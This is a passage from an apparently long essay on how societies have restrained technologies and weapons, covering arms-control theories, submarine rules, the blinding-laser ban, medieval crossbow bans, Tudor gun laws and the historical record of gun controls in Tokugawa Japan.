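Suleyman's explanation for the end of CFCs, that cheaper and safer substitutes existed, is only partly right. In 1987 manufacturers did not yet have good substitutes for many uses. The prospect of a ban gave them a reason to develop some, and each new substitute made it easier for governments to tighten the ban. It also helped that there were few producers, with DuPont alone making about a quarter of the world's CFCs. Governments could bargain with a few companies instead of policing every refrigerator owner, and large chemical companies could hope to sell the replacements.

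Professional norms had more influence over recombinant DNA and geoengineering, where researchers needed funding and their colleagues' respect. Their influence is strongest early on. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, observes that small scientific communities pay great attention to a few prestigious members. That makes their norms effective but fragile. Crutzen, for example, ended the taboo on writing about geoengineering with a single article.

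The public has more influence over a technology once it leaves the laboratory. Local protests stopped a planned nuclear plant at Bodega Bay, California, in the early 1960s. Activists later built national movements out of such campaigns and cited accidents for decades. Regulators also have reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something that goes wrong and rarely thank them for approving something useful. Restraint can then make further restraint more likely. Korzekwa notes that nuclear plants were getting cheaper as companies built more of them until about 1970. When construction slowed, companies gained less of the experience that might have made later plants cheap enough to compete.

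Liability, the duty to pay for harm one causes, can work even where regulation fails. A US court struck down most of a federal ban on asbestos in 1991, but American consumption kept falling, from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to roughly 1,000 tonnes in 2010. Lawsuits had already driven the largest manufacturer into bankruptcy in 1982, and other companies wanted to avoid the same outcome. Substitutes and workplace rules also contributed. Liability would have been much less effective against CFCs, because nobody could trace one person's skin cancer to one company's spray cans.

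One successful rule can also make the next one easier to adopt. Companies complied with the Montreal Protocol's limits on CFCs by switching to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Partly because of that switch, the protocol's members needed a second rule, and in 2016 they added the Kigali Amendment, which requires them to cut HFCs. They could use the fund, reporting system and scientific panel they already had. According to the WMO, 164 parties had ratified the amendment by September 2025. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) reports that the 2022 assessment estimated the amendment will avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100.

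### Weak temptations and costly mistakes

Many items on Maas's list may not have been very tempting. A state with ordinary nuclear weapons gains little from radioactive dust, and a 10-gigaton bomb would destroy far more than any military target. Maas recognises that past projects were easier to stop when they had one owner, an uncertain benefit and no profitable use during development. AI Impacts chose technologies with much larger benefits, but Korzekwa thinks the biggest doubt about its cases is who could have captured those benefits.

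| Case | Possible gain to society | Possible gain to one decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | About $10 billion a year for a large country |
| US nuclear power instead of coal | $16 billion and 20,000 lives a year | Unclear, since customers and the public share most of the benefit |
| COVID-19 challenge trials | Trillions of dollars | Billions of dollars for a vaccine maker, on Heninger's estimate |

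For geoengineering, the benefit to the whole world is 100 to 1,000 times the benefit to any one large country. Even the last entry in the table is uncertain, because Korzekwa doubts that Pfizer or Moderna would have sold many more doses by starting two months earlier. Still, a few billion dollars is enough to tempt most companies, and governments are supposed to care about benefits to the whole public. The cases show that people can forgo large collective gains for decades, but they are much weaker evidence that a company or a state will give up a large gain of its own.

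Critics of nuclear restraint argue instead that it worked but was a mistake. *The axis of US decline*, an essay in the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes the benefits that might have followed if the United States had carried out a 1960s plan for a thousand nuclear plants by 2000. Heninger cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's reactors cost $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage and caused 1,100 deaths a year through air pollution. The same estimate valued the benefits, from less waste and a lower risk of accidents, at $0.2 billion a year. If those figures are right, the policy is good evidence that a democracy can give up a useful technology, but not that doing so makes people safer.

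Restraint that means giving up something valuable may also be harder to keep up once the temptation grows. Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out law in 2025. In the United States, technology companies that need electricity for AI data centres have become major backers of a nuclear revival, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025), which warns that public opposition could still obstruct it. The US government is speeding up approvals, and AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations* argues that this raises serious safety concerns. A new need for electricity is not evidence that the stricter rules were unnecessary. As with recombinant DNA, regulators would need new evidence of that for the change to be the correction of an old mistake rather than erosion.

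Most of the technologies on Maas's list also never came into wide use, so few people had a stake in defending them. The exceptions include CFCs and the working nuclear reactors that Germany and Italy closed. But giving these up did not leave any country vulnerable to a rival, as holding back alone in an arms race can. Italy gave up nuclear power while neighboring France built dozens of reactors, and the main consequence was that Italy bought electricity from France.

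## The view that it depends on the technology

Giving up a weapon can be riskier than closing a reactor, so some scholars look for the traits that make some weapons easier to control than others. In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons* (2015), the legal scholar Sean Watts reviews weapons rules from ancient bans on poison to the nuclear age and identifies six such traits.

| Trait | Effect on regulation |
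|---|---|
| Effectiveness | States rarely give up a weapon that reaches otherwise safe targets or wins wars |
| Novelty | Mixed: states have accepted rules on some new weapons and refused them on others |
| Deployment | Weapons that armed forces already rely on are hard to regulate |
| Medical compatibility | Weapons whose wounds army doctors already know how to treat are hard to regulate |
| Disruptiveness | Powerful states try to restrict weapons that threaten their position, but rarely succeed |
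| Notoriety | Public disgust can make regulation easier |

Watts thinks a weapon's effectiveness may matter most. Incendiary weapons, for example, are unusually good at reaching soldiers in fortified positions. Campaigners have tried hard to outlaw them because of the suffering they cause, but states have agreed only to limit their use near civilians. Gas can also get into fortifications, but it works slowly and can blow back on the army that releases it. States have been much more willing to ban gas than incendiary weapons.

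Rebecca Crootof, another legal scholar, studied only bans and listed eight factors, which Scharre and Lamberth summarise. A ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon causes needless suffering, strikes soldiers and civilians alike, has shown little military usefulness and does only what other weapons can do. It also helps if the ban is narrow and clear, if an earlier treaty covers similar ground, if campaigners and the public support it, and if enough of the right states join. Crootof considers public opinion "far from decisive". Half of these factors concern the ban and the politics around it, so even on this view the weapon's traits are only part of the explanation.

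### Desirability and feasibility

Scharre and Lamberth build on both lists but group the factors under two headings. The first, desirability, is how much states want a control. It rises with how horrible the weapon seems and falls with the weapon's military value. Horribleness includes cruel injuries, civilian deaths and the danger of setting off a war or an arms race. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than gas, but states have banned gas and kept nuclear weapons because no other weapon gives them the same power.

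Feasibility is whether a control can work if states do want it. It has four parts:

- Clarity: everyone knows what the rule forbids.
- Ability to comply: armed forces can obey the rule and still fight.
- Verification: each side can find out whether the others are obeying, through inspectors, spies or satellites.
- Number of states: the fewer that have to cooperate, the better.

Clarity matters most in war, when enemies can hardly negotiate. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that they can still settle on a limit without talking if it is simple and obvious. "No gas" is such a limit, while "some gas" would leave each side guessing how much the other would tolerate, where, and against whom. The rules on bombing before the Second World War were also unclear, because they allowed attacks on military targets, many of them in or near cities.

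### Law and retaliation

Scharre and Lamberth find that the legal status of an agreement has little or no effect on whether states keep it. States have broken binding treaties, especially in wartime, and have kept to informal arrangements. One such arrangement is the Australia Group, whose members have since 1985 limited exports that could be used to make chemical and biological weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided an arms race in neutron bombs, which kill people but leave most buildings standing, without any agreement.

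On this account, armies hold back in war because they fear the enemy will respond in kind. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Morrow found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did the same. Democracies were somewhat more likely to keep obeying a treaty after an opponent violated it, but one-sided restraint was rare.

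Fear of retaliation protects only those who can retaliate. In September 1939 Germany bombed Poland heavily, although it had just promised President Roosevelt not to bomb civilians. Poland managed only one air raid on Germany in return. Retaliation can also destroy a limit that both sides want to keep. On the night of 24 August 1940 German bombers lost their way and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Hitler ordered the Blitz, and neither side held back after that.

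Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, gives law a larger role. Binding agreements give inspectors access, set up ways to resolve disputes and make it harder for a government to withdraw. Informal agreements are quicker to negotiate and easier to adapt, but they are also easier for states to reverse or ignore.

Such a benefit may not show up in the record, because states tend to use treaties and informal deals for different problems. Suppose treaties raise the chance of success on hard problems from 20% to 50%, and informal deals on easy problems also succeed 50% of the time. The two would then have the same success rate, even though the treaties made a large difference. Scharre and Lamberth's finding is more convincing for battlefield conduct, where no court can step in, than for peacetime limits that depend on inspections.

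### How much inspection a deal can bear

Coe and Vaynman turn their argument that inspections can reveal too much into a condition. Let T be the chance that a state's rival would detect secret arming. The lowest T that deters cheating is T<sub>min</sub>. Above some level, T<sub>max</sub>, the rival would learn so much about the state's forces that it would rather attack or build up its own than keep the deal. If spies and satellites alone can provide T<sub>min</sub>, the states can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise they need inspections, and a deal is possible only if

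T<sub>min</sub> ≤ T<sub>max</sub>

A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, shows where T<sub>min</sub> comes from. A state that arms in secret spends 2 on the attempt. If it succeeds, it ends up 40 better off than if its rival had caught and punished it. If it obeys the deal, it is 10 better off than under punishment. A state that cheats loses that 10 if it succeeds, because the new weapon then becomes visible, or if it fails and its rival detects the attempt.

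With a 20% chance of success, the temptation to cheat is 0.2 × 40 − 2 = 6. The expected loss is 10 × (0.2 + 0.8T), which reaches 6 when T is 50%. The same calculation for other chances of success gives:

| Chance that secret arming succeeds | T<sub>min</sub> | Is a deal possible if T<sub>max</sub> is 60%? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | Yes |
| 20% | 50% | Yes |
| 25% | 73% | No |

If it becomes modestly easier for a state to arm, inspections therefore need to be much closer. The condition also explains why Coe and Vaynman expect a ban on producing nuclear material to be easier to monitor than a ban on making bombs from it. Enrichment plants and reactors are large and few, but a state could secretly assemble a bomb at any of many military bases.

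Negotiators can sometimes change the limits by redesigning the inspections. Between 1980 and 1983, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on banning intermediate-range missiles. The Americans had demanded inspections anywhere at any time, but eventually concluded that they could not accept such inspections themselves. In the next round, from 1985 to 1987, they proposed access to only one production plant. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The two governments signed the treaty in 1987.

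Coe and Vaynman treat this as a success for their theory, but Soviet politics had changed as well as the sensor. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985, and Soviet leaders had decided that their generals were exaggerating the danger of inspections. T<sub>max</sub> thus depends partly on what leaders believe, which is hard to know in advance.

### Weapons that resemble civilian goods

Vaynman and Volpe argue that both limits depend on the technology. If outsiders cannot easily distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, they need more information to catch cheating, so T<sub>min</sub> rises. If armed forces and industry use it widely, inspectors who check one item will see many others, so T<sub>max</sub> falls. Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 military technologies on both traits. Some of these changed over time, so the ratings cover 29 episodes.

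| Military and civilian uses | Range of uses | Example | Episodes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | Long-range missiles since 1970 | 2 | Agreements, with few obstacles from the technology |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | Nuclear technology | 6 | Some agreements, either narrow in scope or with intrusive inspections |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | Warships | 16 | Many agreements, with limited inspections or none |
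| Hard to tell apart | Wide | Drones, cyber weapons | 5 | Almost no agreements |

Both problems arose together with anti-satellite weapons. The superpowers tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit them. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so Soviet negotiators wanted any ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but could not find an acceptable way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless. The Reagan administration warned that inspections could expose sensitive information about other American space systems.

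The only exception among the five episodes in the bottom row is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it while building a new biological weapons programme. That fits the theory, but it also shows that states can sign a treaty without obeying it. Vaynman and Volpe mostly explain what kinds of agreement states can reach, and Coe and Vaynman mostly explain whether they reach one. Neither pair says much about how long an agreement will last.

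### Blinding lasers and submarines

In the early 1990s governments worried that armies would soon have lasers designed to blind enemy soldiers. In 1995 they added a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that forbids laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. The drafters set no limit on a laser's power, and new technology might have made such a limit obsolete. Armies may still use "dazzlers", lasers that blind people temporarily. Many armed forces could build the banned weapon, but none had fielded one when Scharre and Lamberth wrote in 2022.

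Submarines had a different history. Russia proposed banning them at the 1899 Hague conference, but the delegates voted the ban down. Many of them thought submarines would be useful only for defending coasts. The old rules for warships still applied to submarines. A captain could stop an enemy merchant ship and search it for war supplies, but had to warn it before attacking and make sure its crew was safe before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its main protection, and it had no room for another ship's crew.

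German submarines mostly obeyed these rules at the start of the First World War. But Britain had armed its merchant ships and told their captains to treat any approaching submarine as hostile. It also blockaded Germany, which responded in February 1915 by declaring that it would sink merchant ships around the British Isles without warning. The United States asked both sides to limit their attacks on merchant ships. Germany agreed, but Britain refused. In May a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people, 128 of them Americans. After further American protests, Germany restrained its captains on and off until January 1917, when it abandoned all limits in the hope of breaking the stalemate.

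After the First World War, Britain proposed a complete ban on submarines. France and others refused, and treaties in 1930 and 1936 repeated the old rules. On the day Britain declared war in 1939, Hitler ordered his navy to follow those rules, but he began to loosen them within weeks. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan a few hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

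Scharre and Lamberth's criteria give these results for the two cases:

| Criterion | Ban on blinding lasers | Rules for submarines |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | Modest, since dazzlers do a similar job | Very high, since submarines could cut off an enemy's supplies |
| Horribleness | High | High |
| Clarity | Good: a ban on one purpose | Poor: attacks allowed in some circumstances, and armed merchant ships blurred the line |
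| Ability to comply | Easy | Nearly impossible without giving up the submarine's advantage |
| Verification | No inspections, though doctors would probably notice the injuries | Sinkings were obvious, though not always their circumstances |
| States needed | Many | A few naval powers |

The submarine rules did at least as well on verification and better on the number of states. They failed because obeying them made submarines nearly useless against merchant ships. Fear of retaliation in kind could also do little to protect the rules, because Britain's blockade already kept most German merchant ships from sailing. The threat of the United States joining the war did restrain Germany for a time.

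Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a complete ban on submarines might have worked. It would have been clearer and physically easier to obey, but states would have had to give up a valuable weapon, which they rarely do according to Scharre and Lamberth's own theory. The laser ban's success is also modest evidence, because armies with dazzlers had little reason to break it.

### Can it predict?

The submarine rules and the laser ban both fit the theory, but Scharre and Lamberth already knew how both had turned out when they chose their criteria. A long list of criteria can fit almost any history. If each of Watts's six traits is either present or absent, there are 64 combinations, and Crootof's eight factors give 256. Vaynman and Volpe's whole set has only 29 episodes, so most combinations would never occur, and nobody could learn from so few cases how much weight each factor deserves.

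The ratings can also be adjusted to fit the outcome. Watts suggests that states may have banned gas partly because it was not very effective. Scharre and Lamberth agree that it would not have changed the outcome of the Second World War, but they note that the threat of gas forces enemy troops to fight in masks, which slows them down and spoils their aim. A writer can therefore stress the weakness of gas to explain why a ban held, or its usefulness to explain why one failed. Similarly, Scharre and Lamberth say that successful rules are usually simple, then explain the complicated American–Soviet missile treaties by saying that only two states had to agree. That may be true, but allowing such exceptions makes the theory harder to refute.

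Even theories with fewer variables can explain the same event differently. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited their missiles in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that military missiles had become easier to distinguish from space rockets because the Soviet Union had moved its missiles into underground silos. Both changes happened at about the same time, so we cannot tell from this case which mattered more.

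Technology also doesn't explain well when agreements begin and end. Battleships were as easy to count in 1936 as in 1922, but Japan let the naval limits expire because it resented its smaller share. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics. Weisiger argues that scholars should ask whether enemies will negotiate at all before asking how to enforce a deal. Whether states adopt a control and keep it depends on politics, though a weapon's traits may limit which controls can work.

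People also draw opposite lessons from the history of landmine controls. Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, cite the landmine ban as a model. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* uses an earlier set of landmine rules to argue that regulating such weapons would work better than banning them.

Watts has made at least one real forecast. In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) applied the six traits to autonomous weapons and concluded that states were unlikely to agree soon to a meaningful treaty on them, mainly because nobody yet knew how effective they would be. Several years passed without such a treaty, but the forecast was easy to get right because most arms control proposals fail.

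Suppose that states consider 100 controls and 10 succeed. Someone who always predicts failure will be right 90% of the time. A useful model might give 20 of the controls a 40% chance of success and the other 80 a 2.5% chance, with 8 of the first group and 2 of the second succeeding. It never rates success as more likely than failure, so a count of right and wrong answers would also give it 90%. Its advantage appears only in a score based on the probabilities, such as the average squared error, which is 0.068 for the model and 0.09 for a forecaster who gives every control a 10% chance.

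A fair test would therefore need probabilities, a deadline and a simple forecast to compare them with. People who do not know the outcome should rate each weapon, using weights they fixed beforehand. They should also define failure by what states do, not by whether a treaty is still in force. For blinding lasers, a forecaster could give the chance that either side fields one within two years of the start of the next war between two states able to build them.

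Submarines suggest that such forecasts are likely to work once a major war has shown what a weapon can do. In 1899 a forecaster using these criteria would probably have rated submarines as minor coastal weapons and expected states to accept limits on them. By 1930 the First World War had shown that submarines could threaten a country's survival and that their captains could not follow the rules safely. A forecaster using the same criteria would then have expected the limits to collapse in the next big naval war, which began nine years later.

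## Firearms: did gun controls last?

Almost anyone could own a crossbow or a gun, whereas submarines belonged to navies, so rulers who wanted to control crossbows and guns had to deal with their own subjects as well as with enemy armies. Two early attempts, a church ban on the crossbow and an English law against guns for all but the rich, have a reputation as hopeless failures, though historians have shown that the English case is less simple. They have also shown that Japan's reputation as the country that gave up guns for more than two centuries is largely undeserved.

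### A ban on bows and a limit on guns

In 1139 the Second Lateran Council, an assembly of church leaders in Rome, forbade the use of crossbowmen and archers against Christians, on pain of a formal curse. Pope Urban II had banned the crossbow in similar terms in 1097. Scharre and Lamberth call the ban a total failure. Armies used crossbows widely by the end of the twelfth century, and in France the crossbow remained the standard archery weapon until firearms gradually replaced it. A Polish study of medieval church teaching, *Zakaz używania łuku i kuszy w średniowiecznej myśli Kościoła katolickiego o wojnie*, also finds that the ban seems to have had little effect.

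One ruler, Conrad III of Germany, may have tried to obey. According to a 1961 magazine article quoted in a discussion on the question-and-answer site History Stack Exchange, he kept crossbows out of his armies for 13 years and urged other rulers to do the same. The article, titled "Unilateral Disarmament", appeared at the height of the Cold War, so its author had a reason to like the story. A military encyclopedia quoted in the same discussion says only that Conrad condemned the weapon in his domains.

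Scharre and Lamberth think the Church objected to the crossbow because it allowed a commoner with little training to kill an armoured knight. They reject the idea that killing at a distance shocked people, since ordinary bows had a longer range. But the council's decree also covered ordinary bows, which knights had faced for centuries. *War and Chivalry*, a history quoted in the online discussion, explains the decree as part of a wider church campaign to reduce bloodshed among Christians, which fits the text better. According to the book, commanders ignored the decree because archers and crossbowmen were so effective. The decree also left armies free to shoot at non-Christians, so crossbow makers stayed in business and soldiers kept up their skills. Hardly anyone seems to have obeyed the ban even at the start, so it is not an example of a control that eroded.

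In 1523 Henry VIII of England forbade anyone who earned less than £100 a year to have a gun. Such limits excluded about 98% of the population, according to *Gun Culture in Early Modern England* (Schwoerer, 2016). Some of these people accepted the rule grudgingly and others deliberately broke it. An act of 1541, *33 Hen. 8, ch. 6*, set a penalty of £10 for illegal possession of a handgun or crossbow, but exempted people who lived within 12 miles of the Scottish border.

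When England went to war with France in 1543, Henry VIII suspended his own rule and let every male subject aged 16 or over shoot handguns, so that they could practise for the defence of the realm. About three years later, in 1546, the year the war ended, he restrained the shooting of handguns again in *A proclamacion diuised by the kynges highnes*. Scharre and Lamberth treat the 1543 reversal as evidence that a country with foreign enemies could not keep guns from its people for long, but the reversal was temporary.

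Many people ignored the rule even in peacetime. *Firearms accidents in sixteenth-century England* (Gunn and Gromelski, 2023) examined about 9,000 coroners' reports on accidental deaths, 96 of which involved guns or gunpowder. The first such death was in 1519. Guns caused well under 1% of accidental deaths until about 1580, and around 2% in the last two decades of the century. Before 1560, craftsmen made up 40% of the gun users in the reports, including a Cambridge shoemaker and a bookbinder. Yeomen (prosperous farmers) were the largest group over the whole century.

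Few shoemakers can have earned £100 a year. Some of these users may have served in the militia or held a royal licence that exempted them from the law, but Gunn and Gromelski also note complaints from the time that people did not observe the gun laws well. The share of accidental deaths is only a rough guide to how far guns had spread, because each gun may also have become more dangerous. A small dog set off one gun by jumping onto a table. The newer firing mechanisms could also go off when somebody put the gun down too heavily, which is how one man shot himself at an inn in Cirencester.

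### The story of Japan's return to the sword

According to tradition, Portuguese travellers brought the first European guns to Japan in 1543. The country was in the middle of a long civil war, and Japanese smiths were soon making guns in large numbers. By 1575 one army could field 10,000 gunners, and in the 1590s the Japanese landed 40,000 in Korea. These figures come from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, as summarised in Watt's review of the book, *A Giant Step Back* (1979).

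Perrin argued that the Japanese began to abandon guns in 1603, when the Tokugawa family took power as shoguns, or military rulers, of a united country. The samurai, Japan's large warrior class, had spent their lives mastering the sword and hated a weapon with which a quickly trained peasant could kill them. The shoguns made gun-making a monopoly and permitted only a tiny output, and gun use gradually stopped. It resumed after 1853, when the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with modern warships. Perrin took this as proof that people can control technology and do not inevitably use whatever they invent. Watt doubted that one closed feudal country during a long peace could prove so much.

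The story became popular with people who otherwise disagree. Enomoto's article *Giving Up the Gun* (2018), which shares its title with Perrin's book, traces how it spread. Supporters of gun control cite Japan as a model, and some credit its low rate of gun deaths today to a centuries-old tradition. The gun-rights advocate David Kopel accepts the same history, but argues that it took a dictatorship to disarm the Japanese and that a democracy should not follow their example. Scharre and Lamberth, who also rely on Perrin, call Japan's restriction on guns one of the most successful weapons restrictions ever.

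Japanese historians have rejected the story since the 1980s, mainly because lords and villages kept records of guns. Enomoto gives these counts of guns that villagers held:

| Place | Year | Guns |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the Kumamoto domain | 1634 | 1,630 |
| Parts of the Kumamoto domain | 1641 | 2,173 |
| Matsumoto domain | 1687 | More than 1,000 |
| Villages on Shiiba mountain | 1745 | 436 |
| Villages on Shiiba mountain | 1836 | 586 |

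In the domain of Kumamoto, the territory of one lord, the number of guns rose by a third in seven years, while the Japanese were supposedly giving them up. The villages on Shiiba mountain had nearly one gun for every two households in 1745. Warriors in Matsumoto had only 200 guns, about a fifth as many as the villagers there. Historians estimate that 150,000 to 200,000 guns were in circulation in Japan. The true number may have been much higher, because the estimate is based on the size of the samurai class and villagers had guns too.

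In 1588 the ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered villagers to surrender their swords, bows, spears and guns, but officials mostly collected blades. Perrin's defenders can cite this order, but its second article mentioned only swords and short swords. According to *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026), a list from Kaga province records 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords and 160 spears but no guns. Hideyoshi's main purpose was to separate warriors from villagers by letting only warriors wear a pair of swords.

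The shoguns had their best reason to disarm villagers in 1637, when an estimated 14,000 of them rebelled in the south-west. The government needed a much larger army, with cannon, to defeat them, and its troops reportedly killed most of the rebels and their families. The lord of Karatsu took 324 guns from the survivors in his domain. The shogun then dismissed him for failing to prevent the revolt, and in 1639 the new lord gave the guns back.

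### What the shoguns controlled

Villagers mostly used guns to hunt and to drive boar and deer away from crops. Howell (2009), in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, argues that people therefore saw guns as farm tools for much of this period, and did not use them in quarrels with one another.

In 1657 Japan's shogunate restricted guns in the Kantō, the region around its capital Edo (now Tokyo), to hunting and protecting crops. From 1661 it required hunters there to have licences. It repeated that order in 1675, which suggests that some local lords had not enforced it. In the 1680s the shogun Tsunayoshi extended similar rules to the rest of the country and appointed a commissioner to find unregistered guns in the Kantō. Hunters usually owned their guns, while farmers in effect borrowed theirs from the lord for a season or a year and received a wooden tag as a licence.

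Villages handled most of the daily administration of gun controls. They kept track of the licences, paid for repairs and asked the lord's permission before replacing a broken gun. Enomoto describes a man who wanted to keep his gun for another year. His village thought him selfish, so it refused and gave the gun to somebody it trusted. Villagers also sealed guns that nobody was using. Neighbours can often judge who is dangerous, but they can also use this power to settle grudges.

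The inspections could be severe. Galindo García reports a survey of 1,040 guns in Matsumoto, with these results:

| Purpose or outcome | Guns |
|---|---|
| Scaring animals from crops | 439 |
| Hunting | 87 |
| Self-defence | 14 |
| Confiscated | 500 |

This is probably the survey behind Enomoto's figure for 1687. If so, villagers had more than 1,000 guns before inspectors took away nearly half of them. Perrin was wrong to think that guns had disappeared, but the count alone makes the controls look weaker than they were.

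The strictest rules concerned the use of guns against people. In 1610 the shogunate forbade villagers to fight over land or water with bows, spears or guns, and threatened to kill everyone in a village that did so. By the mid-eighteenth century it also generally prohibited lords from firing on villagers unless the villagers fired first. Historians think that lords and villagers also had an unspoken agreement. Villagers protesting against high taxes often brought guns, but they fired them as signals. A lord who shot at protesters risked losing his standing with the people he governed. This resembles the restraint that Morrow found in wars between states, where each side's behaviour depended on the other's.

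A late seventeenth-century record from the Edo magistrate's office lists 300 deaths and injuries. Blades apparently caused about 250 of them, so guns could have caused at most about 50. But the authorities watched Edo more closely than the countryside and had checkpoints on the main roads to stop people from smuggling guns in, so the record cannot show how safe the villages were.

Other policies besides the licences also helped keep the peace. Hideyoshi and the shoguns settled disputes between villages in court and took over dealing with bandits and pirates, so villagers had less reason to carry weapons. The effects of these policies are hard to separate from those of the gun rules because the same governments introduced both.

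### Why gun-making declined

One part of Perrin's account has held up better. In 1607 the shogunate ordered gunsmiths to move to the town of Nagahama and to get approval for every order. It approved almost none except its own. From 1609 it paid the smiths a salary whether or not they made guns, so that they would not look for other customers. According to a blog post by lupusyonderboy, *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, for much of the eighteenth century the shogunate ordered 35 large guns one year and 250 small ones the next. A century at that rate would produce about 14,000 guns, enough for fewer than 3% of Japan's half a million samurai. Galindo García gives nearly the same numbers as totals for the nine years from 1706 to 1714. If that is right, output was even lower.

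Historians disagree about the reason. Conrad Totman, in a review of Perrin's book, wrote that "Guns went out of style because war ended." Peter Lorge also argues that peace made guns irrelevant. Alexander Astroth, whom lupusyonderboy quotes, rejects that explanation and argues that the shogunate deliberately ended gun-making and innovation. Once the lords could not get guns at home or from abroad, the shogunate no longer needed new ones itself.

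At Sakai, another centre of the trade, smiths made 3,883 guns in 1653 but only 500 a year or fewer by about 1700. If peace alone had ended the demand, output should not have been so high fifteen years after the last serious revolt. The order of 1607 cannot be the whole explanation either, since the peak came almost half a century later. Galindo García places the steepest falls after the Kantō rules of 1657 and again around 1700, after Tsunayoshi had extended controls to the whole country. That timing supports Astroth's view that government policy mattered, but suggests that limits on owners did as much as limits on makers.

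Official output also excludes guns made in secret. The lord of Sendai sent craftsmen to learn the trade at Kunitomo, a gun-making town, then set up a hidden works in his own domain. It was still producing weapons in the nineteenth century, according to *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, a text from the Japanese ministry that oversees tourism (MLIT). Villagers bought unregistered guns from local smiths because getting a licensed one was slow and officials could refuse. The shogunate kept its control of the big workshops, but both the lord and the villagers found ways around it.

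Innovation stopped or nearly stopped. By 1643 the Japanese knew of the flintlock, which fires without a burning match, but they never adopted it widely. In 1853 the coastal cannon facing Perry's ships were more than 200 years old. They fired six- to eight-pound balls, while Perry's guns fired 64-pound balls.

Perrin and his critics are therefore partly describing different things. The shoguns prevented an arms race among the lords, while farmers kept shooting at boar. The controls succeeded, but they are a poor example of a society choosing to give up a weapon. The shoguns wanted to keep guns from their rivals, and they had other means of doing so. Lords had to travel regularly to Edo with an expensive retinue and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages, so they had little money for weapons and much to lose by rebelling. Japan also had no foreign enemy it needed protection from. Without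 rivals at home or abroad, the shoguns were not under pressure to build weapons in case the other side did.

### From village licences to a near-ban

The licensing system weakened in the nineteenth century. More people lost their land, and some of them joined armed gangs. Between 1805 and 1839 the shogunate issued a series of orders that forbade peasants to practise shooting and told officials to look for hidden guns. Howell reports that inspectors found hidden guns in 498 villages in the Kantō, most of them kept to protect crops. Officials generally registered the guns instead of punishing the owners, which brought the guns back under control but also rewarded people who had ignored the rules.

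Howell dates the larger change to the 1840s, when villagers began to see guns as weapons for use against people. They were afraid of gangs and masterless samurai, and the shogunate could no longer protect them. Villages banded together to drive gangs out with gunfire. Local authorities rewarded them and encouraged them to form patrols, and by the 1860s some villages were asking for military training. The ban on using guns against people had held, with few exceptions, for about 200 years, until officials themselves wanted villagers to break it.

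The government that took power in 1868 did not disarm the country. In 1872 it required licences for military-style guns and left hunting guns alone. An edict of 1876 stopped most people from wearing swords in public but let them keep swords at home.

Japan's strict gun law today comes from the American-led occupation after the Second World War. In August and September 1945 the occupiers ordered Japan to collect all weapons in private hands, because they feared resistance from former soldiers. The Japanese government objected that the police already had a register of civilian guns, and it tried to exempt swords, but the occupiers refused. The police searched homes and helped spread a rumour that American troops had special detectors and would court-martial anyone they caught with a weapon. Some people buried their guns. By the end of March 1946 the authorities had collected more than 800,000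 handguns, rifles and machine guns, and almost 900,000 Japanese swords.

In June 1946, during the American-led occupation of Japan, an ordinance banned civilian possession of guns and swords, except for licensed hunting guns and valuable artistic swords. Japan kept the ban after regaining its independence in 1952, and in 1958 it replaced the ordinance with a law that is still in force, with amendments. The ban has therefore lasted about 80 years. Enomoto does not think foreign pressure explains its survival, because Japanese officials soon began to propose measures of their own and the public came to support the law. Why officials and the public did so is still an open question.

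How many guns people own is a separate matter from how strict the law is. According to Karp (2017), the number of privately owned guns in Japan rose during the twentieth century but was falling quickly by 2017. Buyers elsewhere were then acquiring about 20 million new guns a year. Although Karp is a specialist, he also repeats Perrin's mistaken claim that Japan eradicated guns four centuries ago.

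People can get around a strict licensing law by making a gun themselves. In July 2022 a man killed Japan's former prime minister Shinzo Abe with a gun he had built at home. 3D printers make this easier because they can produce a gun's plastic parts from a downloaded design. No dealer checks the maker's licence, and the gun has no serial number for the police to trace. Japanese villagers similarly evaded controls by buying unregistered guns from local smiths, but neighbours might notice what a smith was selling, and they may not notice someone printing a gun at home.

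### Where control tightened and where it loosened

War and disorder seem at first to explain when governments tightened or relaxed their rules:

| Place and time | Conditions | Gun controls |
|---|---|---|
| England, 1543 | War with France | Suspended |
| England, 1546 | War ends | Restored |
| Japan, 1657–1687 | Peace, with some banditry | Tightened |
| Japan, 1840s–1860s | Gangs, and later foreign warships | Loosened |
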